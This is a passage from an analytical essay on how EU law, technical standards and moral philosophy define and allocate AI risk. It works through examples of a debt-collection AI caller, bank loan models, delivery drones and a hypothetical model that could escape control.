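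Risk hacking is also possible under ISO's definition, since an organisation can choose convenient objectives or forecasts. But a harm-centred assessment that reports ten wrongful calls when there were 1,000 is wrong, whatever the firm's objectives.

### What the definition leaves out

The debt-collection firm might never have to make this assessment. Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and the relevant entry on the Act's list covers systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). A caller that only asks people for money does neither, so it is probably not high-risk. Its classification would be less clear if it also ranked debtors by their ability to pay. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify such cases.

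For systems that aren't high-risk, the Act only encourages companies to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily. The caller would have to make clear that it was an AI system, and data protection law would still apply, but nobody would have to estimate how many people it phoned by mistake. The Act's harm-centred definition can describe the harm to these 1,000 people better than ISO's can, but the Act probably does nothing more for them.

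Even the provider of a high-risk system can leave some harms out of its risk assessment. Article 1 of the Act mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment, but Article 9 refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose an AI system that manages a water supply drains a remote wetland without affecting anyone's health or rights. That isn't a harm under the draft standard, so the provider needn't assess it in advance. But serious harm to the environment counts as a "serious incident", so the provider might still have to report the damage afterwards.

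Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or the information it supplies. A company that sells hiring software can correct a bias against older applicants, but it can do little about recruiters losing their jobs when the software works as intended.

Assessing one company's system at a time can also miss harm that arises when many companies use similar systems. Suppose ten banks each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given creditworthy applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use the same loan model and the same data, the chance is 10%, and those applicants can't get a loan from any of the ten. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, so an assessment of a single bank's system could miss the difference. A provider that sold to all ten banks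 could notice it, but ten separate providers that trained their models on the same records might not.

### The objection about opportunities

Defenders of the management definition have a different complaint, that a definition based on harm can't weigh opportunities. Suppose an AI system reads 100,000 breast scans a year. It misses 20 cancers that doctors would have found, and finds 120 that they would have missed. An assessor using the harm-based definition records the 20 as a risk but can't count the 120. If the hospital waits a year for a version that misses only ten, 100 fewer cancers are found that year. The better version finds ten more a year, so it would take ten years to make up for the delay.

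An assessor using ISO's definition could put both effects in the same assessment, provided finding cancers was one of the hospital's objectives. This is an advantage because a regulator who saw only the harms might well keep a useful system off the market.

Defining risk as harm still lets people consider benefits at another stage. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, uses the harm-centred definition and lets a manufacturer ask whether a device's medical benefits outweigh a residual risk that it can't practicably reduce. The balancing analysis does something similar for regulation. Keeping the figures for harm and benefit separate also prevents a net gain of 100 from hiding the 20 people whose cancers the system misses.

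The objection is stronger when the benefits go to outsiders. Suppose a third version of the debt-collection caller tells 5,000 struggling debtors a year about free debt advice. A harm-centred assessor would record no risk and so no difference. ISO's definition would also miss this benefit if the advice didn't affect any of the firm's objectives.

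## Risk to people's rights

An assessor who counts every harm and benefit can still approve a system that injures a few people and helps many others. Legal rights restrict such trades. Under a rights-based framing, the assessor asks whether a system interferes with a person's rights, and whether the organisation behind it could justify the interference to that person. Benefits to other people can be part of the justification, but it isn't enough for them to outweigh the loss.

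### The test in Article 52(1)

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects dignity, privacy, personal data and many other interests. Governments may limit most of these rights, but only under the conditions in Article 52(1), which judges usually apply as a series of questions.

The first question is whether there is an interference with a right. An interference needs a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how it might affect them. It must have a legitimate aim, which can be a public interest or the protection of someone else's rights. It must also be necessary, so a government can't choose a measure if a less intrusive one would work as well. The burden on the person must be proportionate to the aim, and the essence of the right must remain intact. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's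 communications compromised the essence of the right to privacy.

An interference that fails any one of these conditions violates the right, so even a very important aim can't make up for a missing legal basis. In a calculation of expected harm, by contrast, a low enough probability can offset almost any severity.

Judges consider how serious an interference with a right is when reaching a decision, as Malgieri and Santos (2025) show from the case law in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that a search engine's economic interest alone couldn't justify a potentially serious interference with privacy. In 2016 it held that only the fight against serious crime could justify a law making companies store records of people's communications and locations. A more serious interference also calls for clearer and more precise rules, according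 to the EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators* (2024). In its *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025), the European Commission tells its officials to look for possible limits on rights before they consult the public on a proposal, and to check for less intrusive alternatives.

### One wrongful call

Version B of the debt-collection caller pursues 1,000 people, and one of them might be a woman whose phone number used to belong to a debtor. She would normally sue the firm under data protection law, because the Charter mainly binds public bodies, but a judge would consider similar questions in either case.

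| Question | Her case |
|---|---|
| Is there an interference? | Yes. The firm linked her number to someone else's debt and phoned her at home |
| Does it have a basis in law? | Doubtful. The firm may use personal data to collect debts, but it must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate |
| Is the aim legitimate? | Yes. Creditors have a right to their property |
| Is it necessary? | Probably not. The firm could check each number for 50p |
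| Is it proportionate? | Probably not. The checks would cost 2.5% of the firm's profit in an ordinary year |
| Is the essence of the right intact? | Probably. She can have the number deleted, and the firm knows little else about her |

The firm could reply that nobody can phone 100,000 people without making some mistakes. This reply would be much stronger if each check cost £15, because checking every number would then take 75% of the firm's profit. A judge might accept a cheaper precaution, such as asking for the debtor by name and deleting the number if the person who answers says it is wrong.

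The table lists the firm's objective of collecting debts as an aim that the firm has to defend to somebody else, and it leaves out the other 999 people. If the firm cut its mistakes from 1,000 a year to one, a harm-centred assessor would record a 99.9% improvement, but the person affected by the remaining mistake could still ask for a justification. She might well lose, since the firm could show that it had taken great care, but it couldn't defend itself by pointing to the debtors it had undercharged.

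### Bans and their exceptions

The EU's legislators did much of this weighing in advance in Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring and building face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. The list grew from eight bans to ten this year, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments.

Some of the bans still depend on harm. For example, the ban on using AI to exploit a person's age, disability or poverty applies only if this distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An AI debt-collection caller might break this rule if it frightened pensioners into taking out ruinous loans, but it wouldn't break it just by phoning the wrong person.

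The exceptions to the ban on live face recognition by police resemble the Charter's test. Police may use it in public places to search for particular victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need a national law that allows it and an assessment of its effects on rights. Except in urgent cases, they also need prior permission from a judge or an independent authority. Police couldn't use live face recognition to identify everyone at a demonstration, because they wouldn't be looking for anyone in particular. They could still film the demonstration and search the video for a suspect afterwards, which the Act restricts but doesn't ban.

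The two new bans, which followed the Grok episode, cover sexual images of children and intimate images of identifiable people who haven't consented. The European Parliament and Council distinguish between providers and deployers. A provider may not offer a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make them. Consent must come from the person depicted, so a woman who has never used the system can refuse an image that its user and provider both want.

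However, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The legislators expressly excluded pictures of partial nudity that don't reveal intimate parts. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, so the ban probably wouldn't have covered those pictures. The women could still use national laws on privacy and image rights.

The legislators explained this narrow scope partly by applying the Charter's test to the ban itself, which interferes with freedom of expression and with companies' freedom to conduct a business, also a Charter right. They considered the interference justified because the bans were "closely tailored" and left the essence of both freedoms intact. A provider's safeguards can be adequate if they sufficiently reduce the likelihood of prohibited images, so someone applying the ban may still have to estimate a probability.

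### Assessments before a system is used

The European Union's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure.

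The bank with the loan model would therefore have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment. It must describe how and how often it will use the model, which groups the model is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how people will oversee the model and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 doesn't require the bank to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, although this question is central to the Charter's test.

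A private employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants generally doesn't have to make this assessment, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. The debt-collection firm doesn't either, since its AI caller is probably not high-risk. The July amendments didn't change which deployers must make the assessment, but they now let a deployer cite or copy relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment. The Commission's AI Office is to produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to help deployers comply. The duty starts in December 2027.

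Many more companies have to carry out data protection impact assessments. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs one before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It has to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what risks it poses to people, and what measures would reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts. A system that made 100,000 calls a year about people's debts would probably need an assessment, whatever its status under the AI Act.

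The EU's data protection authorities explained in 2017 guidelines that this assessment is made from the perspective of data subjects, the people whose data an organisation processes. They contrasted it with risk management in fields such as information security, which focuses on the organisation. According to Malgieri and Santos, the same authorities had complained in 2014 that people "wrongly presented" the risk-based approach as an alternative to data protection rights. The authorities wanted organisations to use the approach to adjust how much they did to comply.

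The firm could still overlook the woman with the recycled phone number. She is a data subject, but the firm thinks of its list as a list of debtors, so if it asked data subjects for their views, it would probably ask debtors. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, has consulted on a common template for these assessments. In response, *comments on the template for dpia* (2026) suggested adding an "assessment of compliance with fundamental rights at stake", with a justification.

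### The Council of Europe's method and treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has developed a broader method, called HUDERIA, for assessing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in 2024. Assessors first study the context, including whether AI is suitable at all, and consult people whom the system might affect. They then assess how grave, widespread, reversible and probable each potential impact is. Finally, they plan how to avoid or reduce the impacts, and how to put right or compensate for any that remain.

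HUDERIA isn't binding. Its users score or rate some of the same things as a harm-centred assessor, but they consider each one separately, so they don't overlook a grave or irreversible impact because one number is small. Gasiola and colleagues think the method supports putting severity before probability.

HUDERIA can help governments carry out the Council of Europe's (2024) AI convention. The convention requires each party to have measures for identifying and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

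The convention isn't in force yet. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, the EU's.

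Even once in force, the convention may do little about private companies in some countries. Governments must address the risks that companies create, but they can either apply the convention's obligations to companies or take other suitable measures. Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply them through the AI Act, so for most companies the convention would add little to the Act and would leave its gaps unfilled.

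### Whether rights fit on a scale

All these assessments require someone to judge how serious an effect on rights is, and legal scholars disagree about whether this makes sense. In *A risk to a right?* (2016), Niels van Dijk, Raphaël Gellert and Kjetil Rommetveit argued that the GDPR combined risk and rights, two ideas from different traditions, and that each could change the other's meaning in unpredictable ways. A risk assessor predicts events and looks for ways to make them less likely, while a judge hears both sides and decides what one party owes the other. If a manager rates a wrongful call as a "low" risk to rights, the woman's claim against the firm becomes a low-priority task for the manager without anyone having heard her side.

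Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime* (2022), argue that rights mark moral boundaries and protect human dignity, and aren't measurable objects or natural phenomena. On Malgieri and Santos's reading, Yeung and Bygrave treat a risk to a right as uncertainty about whether a new practice would violate it, and recommend caution where the answer is unclear. The advantage is that a company can't excuse a clear violation by showing that it did little damage. The philosopher and lawyer Mireille Hildebrandt similarly points out that a court can find a violation without proof of harm.

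This view makes it hard to set priorities. Suppose a regulator with one inspector receives two complaints about the debt-collection firm. A lawyer is 95% sure that the wrongful calls are illegal, but only 50% sure about a second practice, in which the firm analyses the voice of every person it calls to detect signs of distress and sells the results. The regulator can't work out from the legal uncertainty which complaint matters more. Yeung and Bygrave contrast reading one private letter with reading five years of someone's diaries. They suggest considering how blameworthy a violation is, how large it is and how many people it affects, but this means accepting that some intrusions are worse than others.

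Malgieri and Santos agree that a court either finds a violation or doesn't, but argue that interferences vary in severity. Staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with the stranger's private life. Filming the stranger is worse, filming through a living room window is worse still, and filming someone in the toilet is among the most serious interferences. They also warn against measuring only damage, because people may focus on what they can quantify, such as lost money and, to some extent, injuries, and ignore everything else.

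Malgieri and Santos propose three kinds of evidence for judging severity. An assessor first looks at which rules a practice breaks, how seriously the law treats the breach, how long it lasts, how many people it could reach and whether anyone can reverse it. The assessor then asks how serious the breach seems to the individual, to the person's group and to society, and finally looks at the consequences in people's lives. The assessor rates each factor low, medium or high. Malgieri and Santos want a person to judge the case as a whole, and they reject combining the ratings with a mathematical formula. They leave out the company's intentions, which they think matter for the fine but not for the severity.

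Alessandro Mantelero, who has developed methods for rights assessments, also relies on expert judgement. He bases severity on how grave the effect is and how much effort it would take to overcome. The experts draw on case law and give ranges rather than precise measurements.

Gasiola and colleagues add that regulators who can't inspect every system have to rank them. They accept that money is a poor unit for many rights, although courts do sometimes award it. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his data abroad. If all 1,000 people wrongly called won that much, the debt-collection firm would owe €400,000 a year, several times the cost of checking its numbers. Gasiola and colleagues instead recommend an ordinal scale, which ranks interferences with rights without measuring how far apart they are. Court rulings that one interest outweighs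 another provide evidence about the ranking.

An ordinal scale can mislead when someone does arithmetic with it. In the table below, an assessor multiplies a likelihood rating from 1 to 3 by a severity score. The first set of severity scores rises evenly, and the second is one of the geometric scales that some scholars favour.

| Interference | Likelihood | Severity | Product if severity is 1, 2 or 3 | Product if severity is 1, 4 or 16 |
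|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caller phones someone who owes nothing | High (3) | Low | 3 | 3 |
| The caller tells a debtor's employer about the debt | Low (1) | Medium | 2 | 4 |

The wrongful call comes first under one set of scores and second under the other, though both sets put low, medium and high in the same order. Malgieri and Santos avoid this problem by not multiplying the scores, but two careful assessors could then reach different conclusions from the same ratings.

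Public opinion is also an imperfect guide to severity. If most people don't mind when the police scan the faces of an unpopular minority, the interference will seem less severe to society than to the minority, and the assessor has to decide whose view to give more weight. Court decisions are an imperfect guide too, because judges weigh a particular interference against the reasons for it in that case. Data protection may outweigh a company's commercial interest in one case but not in the next, so the decisions may not produce a single ranking.

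Both sides accept that interferences differ in seriousness, and that a court's finding of a violation has no degrees. A rating can help the firm decide which problem to fix first, or a regulator decide whom to inspect, but it can't show that an interference is justified. Most assessors would probably give a wrongful call a low rating, yet the call would still fail the necessity test if the firm could have avoided it for 50p.

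### The rights annex to the draft standard

These ideas have to be turned into instructions for companies in prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management. The May 2026 draft has an annex of about five pages on fundamental rights. The annex's text isn't public, but DIN has published the draft's detailed table of contents. It lists who has a legal duty to respect a right, the right's scope, strength and "character", criteria for accepting an interference, and ways to assess the interference's extent.

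The annex is informative, so a provider can follow the standard without using it. The binding part requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company selling the loan model could therefore decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, as long as it could defend its criteria.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a draft of the companion standard, quotes an earlier definition of severity from prEN 18228, which gives some idea of the drafters' approach. For rights, severity should reflect the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether those people are children or otherwise at particular risk, and whether anyone can remedy the harm. This is close to the approach of Malgieri and Santos.

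The companion draft also had an informative annex that advised providers to consult directly with people whom a system might affect, starting before design begins, or with human rights organisations if that wasn't possible. It suggested discussing the criteria for acceptable risk, among other topics. Following this advice would give outsiders a say in criteria that the main standard leaves to the provider, but the provider could choose not to follow it. CEN and CENELEC also planned a separate standard on assessing impacts on fundamental rights, but the AI Standards Hub's *Impact assessment in the context of the EU Fundamental Rights* still listed it as a "pre-draft" in October 2024.

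Some scholars doubt that standards committees should deal with these questions. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that harmonised standards are supposed to stay technical and avoid political judgements, and that the bodies writing them lack legitimacy. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of this criticism. Private bodies write the standards without democratic debate, and the Official Journal doesn't publish their full text, even though the Court of Justice considers harmonised standards part of EU law.

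Ho-Dac nevertheless concludes that the AI standards should cover fundamental rights. The AI Act is meant to protect these rights, so a standard without them would omit much of what providers have to do. Engineers who would never read a court judgment could also learn about rights from a standard. Ho-Dac is a volunteer member of France's AI standards committee, so she knows the process well but also has some stake in it.

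Her argument is convincing for questions of method. A committee can reasonably specify how to find the people a system affects, what to test and what to record. Deciding how many people a bank may wrongly reject is more like legislation, and the drafters avoided that decision by leaving the figure to providers. This doesn't answer the objection about legitimacy, because a company has even less of a democratic mandate than a committee.

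### What rights leave out

A court can usually act only when someone's right is at stake, so it can do little about the gradual loss of trust in recordings. A remote wetland has no rights under the Charter, which mentions the environment only as something EU policies should protect. Courts can sometimes address this problem by letting organisations sue. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights turned away four women who complained individually about Switzerland's climate policy, but ruled in favour of their association.

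People who haven't been born yet are harder to include. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because the law left too much of the burden until after 2030. The court relied on the rights of young people already alive. It held that the state had a duty to protect future generations, but that they didn't yet have fundamental rights of their own. Under this reasoning, nobody could bring a case in the name of people born in 2060 if an AI system did lasting damage to the institutions they would depend on.

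Rights also bind states more firmly than companies. Under Article 51, the Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice has let people rely on a few Charter provisions against private employers, as in *Egenberger* (2018), a case about religious discrimination. But people usually need a law such as the GDPR to enforce their rights against a company. If legislators weakened the GDPR's rule on accurate data, the woman with the recycled number would have a weaker claim against the firm. She could argue that the state had failed to protect her, but stopping the calls that way would take much longer.

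Losing control of AI would affect the right to life, and states have some duty to act before anyone dies. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip near Istanbul. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act, and that governments must regulate dangerous activities. A similar argument could apply to a government that ignored clear warnings about an AI developer. But a judge would have to decide how real the danger was and what the government should have known, and experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some philosophers think people also have a moral right not to be put at serious risk, even if no disaster follows.

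A case about gradual disempowerment would be even harder to bring. If 1,000 employers replaced their staff with AI, each could do so lawfully, and every former worker could still vote, speak and join a union. A lawyer could show that the government no longer depended on these workers' taxes, but would struggle to name a right that anyone had interfered with.

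## Who may accept a risk on behalf of others

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a harm or a right, somebody has to decide how much risk other people should bear. Changing the definition of risk does little to change who decides. Under ISO 31000, the debt-collection firm sets its own risk criteria and accepts its own residual risk. If the firm built its own caller and also used it to score people's credit, it would be the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. Under the draft standard prEN 18228, its assessor would then have to consider the 1,000 people whom version B wrongly pursues. But the firm would still decide whether 1,000 was too many, because the draft lets the provider set acceptable risk levels.

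The draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part, requires the provider to have a policy for setting its criteria and includes an annex on the evidence behind them. A regulator could therefore at least ask the provider how it arrived at its figure.

People have more say while a company is testing a system than after launch. The draft notes that participants in tests under real-world conditions may have to give informed consent, and the AI Act generally requires it. The firm would normally need consent from 500 people to try out version B on them before launch, but after launch it could phone 100,000 people a year without asking any of them.

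### What "acceptable" means in Article 9

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce risk until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgment, but in practice it is usually the provider, which in most cases certifies its own system.

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) describes Article 9 as a backup to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and human oversight. The Act's drafters assumed that some risks would remain after a provider had met all of those requirements. Article 9 requires the provider to find the remaining risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The judgement about acceptability therefore covers whatever risks the more specific rules don't address.

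The legislators disagreed about how far providers should go in reducing risks. The European Commission's original proposal required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) that this was unworkable because a company can always take one more precaution. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on a strict reading of the same phrase. ISO clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew where to stop, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

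Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. A judge considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save many lives but make driving nearly pointless. But if a system remains very dangerous after every feasible precaution and does little good, a reasonable provider wouldn't release it.

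They also recommended the British safety principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so the company must still take a precaution that costs somewhat more than it saves. In the 1980s, Britain's safety regulator suggested to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that companies could have to take precautions costing up to twice their benefits when the risk to the public was low, and up to ten times when it was high.

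In the debt-collection example, checking every number prevents £60,000 of harm a year. The table shows whether the firm would have to check them all at different costs, using a disproportion factor of two for ALARP.

| Cost of each check | Yearly cost | As far as possible | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50p | £50,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| £1 | £100,000 | Required | Not required | Required |
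| £15 | £1,500,000 | Required | Not required | Not required |

ALARP protects outsiders more than the ordinary test does, without demanding the impossible. But the result depends on the £60,000 and the factor of two, and a firm that chose both figures could usually make an expensive precaution look unreasonable. The principle works better when a public body sets the limits, because a company can then argue about its own estimates but not about the limits. Britain's regulator, for example, gives one in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that the public should normally have to bear from a workplace hazard, and treats one in a million as broadly acceptable.

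In the final Act, the legislators adopted the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but dropped two other parts of Parliament's text. One would have required the risk to be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Dropping the other, which brought in experts and external stakeholders where relevant, matters more for third parties because it would have given some of them a place in the decision.

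Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless reads the final Act as a form of ALARP. On this reading, a provider must keep reducing risk until further steps would be grossly disproportionate, and must not deploy a system if even the best available measures leave an unacceptable risk. This is a sensible way to apply the Act, but the phrase "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost, so a court could interpret the Act more strictly. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act contains no numerical limits for harms such as bias. Developers make the initial choices, and he expects standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time, though the draft risk standard suggests that standards bodies may not.

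A provider can also look to the "state of the art", which the draft defines as currently and generally accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. This helps if most companies are careful. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that in 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If the leading companies all relax their standards to keep up with one another, good practice could become less safe without anyone deciding that the public should bear more risk.

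### Those exposed, those who benefit and those who decide

Philosophers have studied this problem separately from the law. Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, ask who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. The three can be the same person, as when a climber attempts a difficult route alone, or separate groups.

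| Activity | Exposed | Benefit | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient chooses an operation | The patient | The patient, and the surgeon who earns a fee | The patient, on the surgeon's advice |
| A firm uses version B | People whose numbers are wrongly on its list | The firm and its clients | The firm |
| A developer trains a model it might lose control of | Everyone | Investors, staff, users and perhaps most other people | The developer |

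Hermansson and Hansson suggest asking whether the people exposed to a risk also benefit from it, whether the risks and benefits are fairly distributed, and whether compensation could make the distribution fairer. They also ask how much control the people exposed have over the decision, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker profits from exposing them.

Version B does badly on nearly all of these. The people it wrongly calls gain nothing, don't know they are on the list and can't influence the firm, which profits by not checking. An assessor could find all this out without knowing the probability of a wrongful call. The patient's operation might be far more dangerous than Version B and still raise fewer ethical problems.

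The model helps identify who has been left out, but Hermansson and Hansson don't turn the answers into a score. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient makes a decision for someone else and earns money from it, yet few people would object. So an assessor still needs an account of when it is acceptable to put another person at risk.

### A right not to be put at risk

People may have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, a view David McCarthy defended in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997). If someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the gun doesn't fire, the stranger is unhurt and may never find out, yet most people would think the player had wronged the stranger. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed such cases in *Imposing Risks* (1985).

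The standard objection to a general right against being put at risk is that it would forbid ordinary activities such as driving to a shop, which puts pedestrians at some risk. Thomson's example was a person who lights a gas stove to make coffee and so creates a tiny chance of an explosion that would kill a neighbour. Few people would say the neighbour may forbid this. Thomson doubted that there was any such general right, although she took high risks more seriously.

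A defender could limit the right to risks above some threshold, such as one in a million a year. This would permit the coffee, but small risks add up. If 1,000 companies each exposed a person to a one-in-a-million chance of death, no company would cross the threshold, but the person's total risk would be about one in 1,000.

McCarthy replies that a right can exist even if infringing it is sometimes permissible. The driver may go to the shop, but owes the pedestrian something in return, perhaps careful driving and compensation if there is an accident. This seems right, and it puts the burden of justification on the person who creates the risk. However, it doesn't determine which risks are justified, which was the problem the right was supposed to solve.

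Hansson gives a fuller answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but he accepts exposing a person to risk if this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Other drivers put you at risk, for example, but you may drive too, or at least take a bus and eat food that came by lorry. On this view, drivers don't need your consent for each journey, but larger benefits to other people aren't enough to justify putting you at risk.

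Version B would probably fail this test. The people it wrongly calls don't get to make careless demands of the firm in return, and version A would collect the same debts without troubling them. The firm might reply that cheap debt collection keeps interest rates down for everyone who borrows. This argument is weak here, but it exposes a difficulty in Hansson's view. If the relevant system is the whole economy, almost any company can claim that its victims benefit from the system somehow, but if it is a single product, even a hospital's building works might fail the test. Somebody has to decide what the system includes, and a company would have a reason to define it broadly.

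### Chances before the event and losses after it

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the contractualist T. M. Scanlon argues that an action is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People object on their own behalf, so a contractualist compares the strongest individual objections on each side. A thousand people's small conveniences don't add up to an objection as strong as that of one person who would die.

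Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. The *ex ante* view bases a person's objection on their prospects before the event, so a one-in-a-million chance of death gives them only a very weak objection. The *ex post* view bases objections on the losses people end up with. If a company exposes 60 million people to that chance, about 60 of them will die, so on this view each of those people has an objection based on losing their life.

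Sophia Reibetanz argued for the second approach in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). She thought that if we know a principle will seriously harm someone, we should count that harm in full, even if we can't yet tell who the person is. Otherwise a company could weaken the objections to its product by spreading the danger among more people. Critics reply that this would rule out air travel, since planes occasionally crash on people who never fly, and their objection to being killed is stronger than any passenger's interest in a holiday.

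Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). On this view, a vaccine that gives every child a much better chance of survival is justifiable to each of them, although a few will die from it. One objection is that the view could also justify choosing one person by lottery for a lethal medical experiment, since everybody's chance of being chosen would be tiny. Frick answers that each step has to be justifiable when it is taken. Once the lottery has picked someone, the experimenters can no longer tell that person that the risk is small, whereas vaccination never requires anyone to harm a known victim.

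His answer has a practical consequence for companies that collect data. After a year of using version B, the firm might be able to work out which numbers were likely to be wrong. If it did, it could no longer defend itself to the people at those numbers by citing the average risk of 1%, because it would know that their risk was much higher.

### Two test cases

Suppose a company offers drone deliveries to 10,000 wealthy subscribers in a country of 60 million. An AI system flies the drones, and each resident has a one in 30 million chance every year of being killed by a falling drone, so the company should expect two deaths a year. Each subscriber values the service at £1,000 a year more than it costs. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, which is roughly what the British government assumes, the yearly gain is £10 million and the expected loss is £4 million.

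In the second case, a developer wants to run a new AI model that has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of escaping control and killing all eight billion people. The model also discovers medicines that reduce the average person's yearly chance of death by one in 5,000. The expected loss is 800,000 lives a year, as in the earlier example, and the expected gain is 1.6 million.

| View | Drones | New model |
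|---|---|---|
| Compare total expected gains and losses | Allow | Allow |
| Nobody may ever put others at risk | Forbid | Forbid |
| Hansson's fair system | Forbid, unless the company shares the benefits | Allow, if the system is fair and everyone gains |
| Contractualism, *ex ante* | Allow | Allow, if everyone gains |
| Contractualism, *ex post* | Forbid | Unclear |

The three views treat the drone service differently. On the *ex ante* view, no resident's objection to a risk worth about 7p a year is as strong as a subscriber's objection to losing £1,000. On the *ex post* view, two people will probably die for the sake of faster shopping. Hansson's view is the most useful here because it suggests a remedy. The company could charge each subscriber another £400 a year, which would still leave them £600 better off, and spend the £4 million on drones that carry defibrillators to anyone having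 a heart attack. Residents would then be safer with the service than without it, provided the defibrillators saved more than two lives a year and everyone had a fair share of the protection.

The second case is harder because everyone shares the danger. An *ex post* contractualist has to decide how to treat a harm that probably won't happen. If any possible death counts in full, driving is forbidden again. If the strength of the objection depends on the chance that somebody will die, the objection to the drones is much stronger, because that chance is about 86% for the drones and 0.01% for the model. Yet the expected number of deaths from the model is 400,000 times higher. This bad result arises because the deaths from the model would all happen together.

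The *ex ante* view also has a problem, because the averages hide large differences between people. A ten-year-old in Britain has less than a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year from any cause. No medicine could reduce her risk this year by as much as the model increases it. She might benefit later in life, but an elderly cancer patient benefits immediately, so the two could reasonably disagree about whether to run the model.

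None of these views easily accounts for what makes the second case a catastrophe. If everyone dies, nobody is left to mourn, pay compensation or change the rules, as others can after one person's death, and there will be no future generations. Britain's safety regulator is stricter about accidents that kill many people. In 2001 it proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable above one in 5,000 a year. If that limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be one in 800 billion a year. The regulator never meant its figure for such a case, but a risk of one in 10,000 would be 80 million times that limit.

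The risk estimate may matter more than the choice of moral theory. With the ranges used earlier for loss of control, the model could cause from about 10,000 to 65 million expected deaths a year to save 1.6 million lives. Hardly anyone would accept it at the higher figure, but most people might at the lower one. Whoever chooses the estimate therefore largely makes the decision, and at present the developer usually chooses it and also profits from going ahead.

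### Who is claiming the decision now

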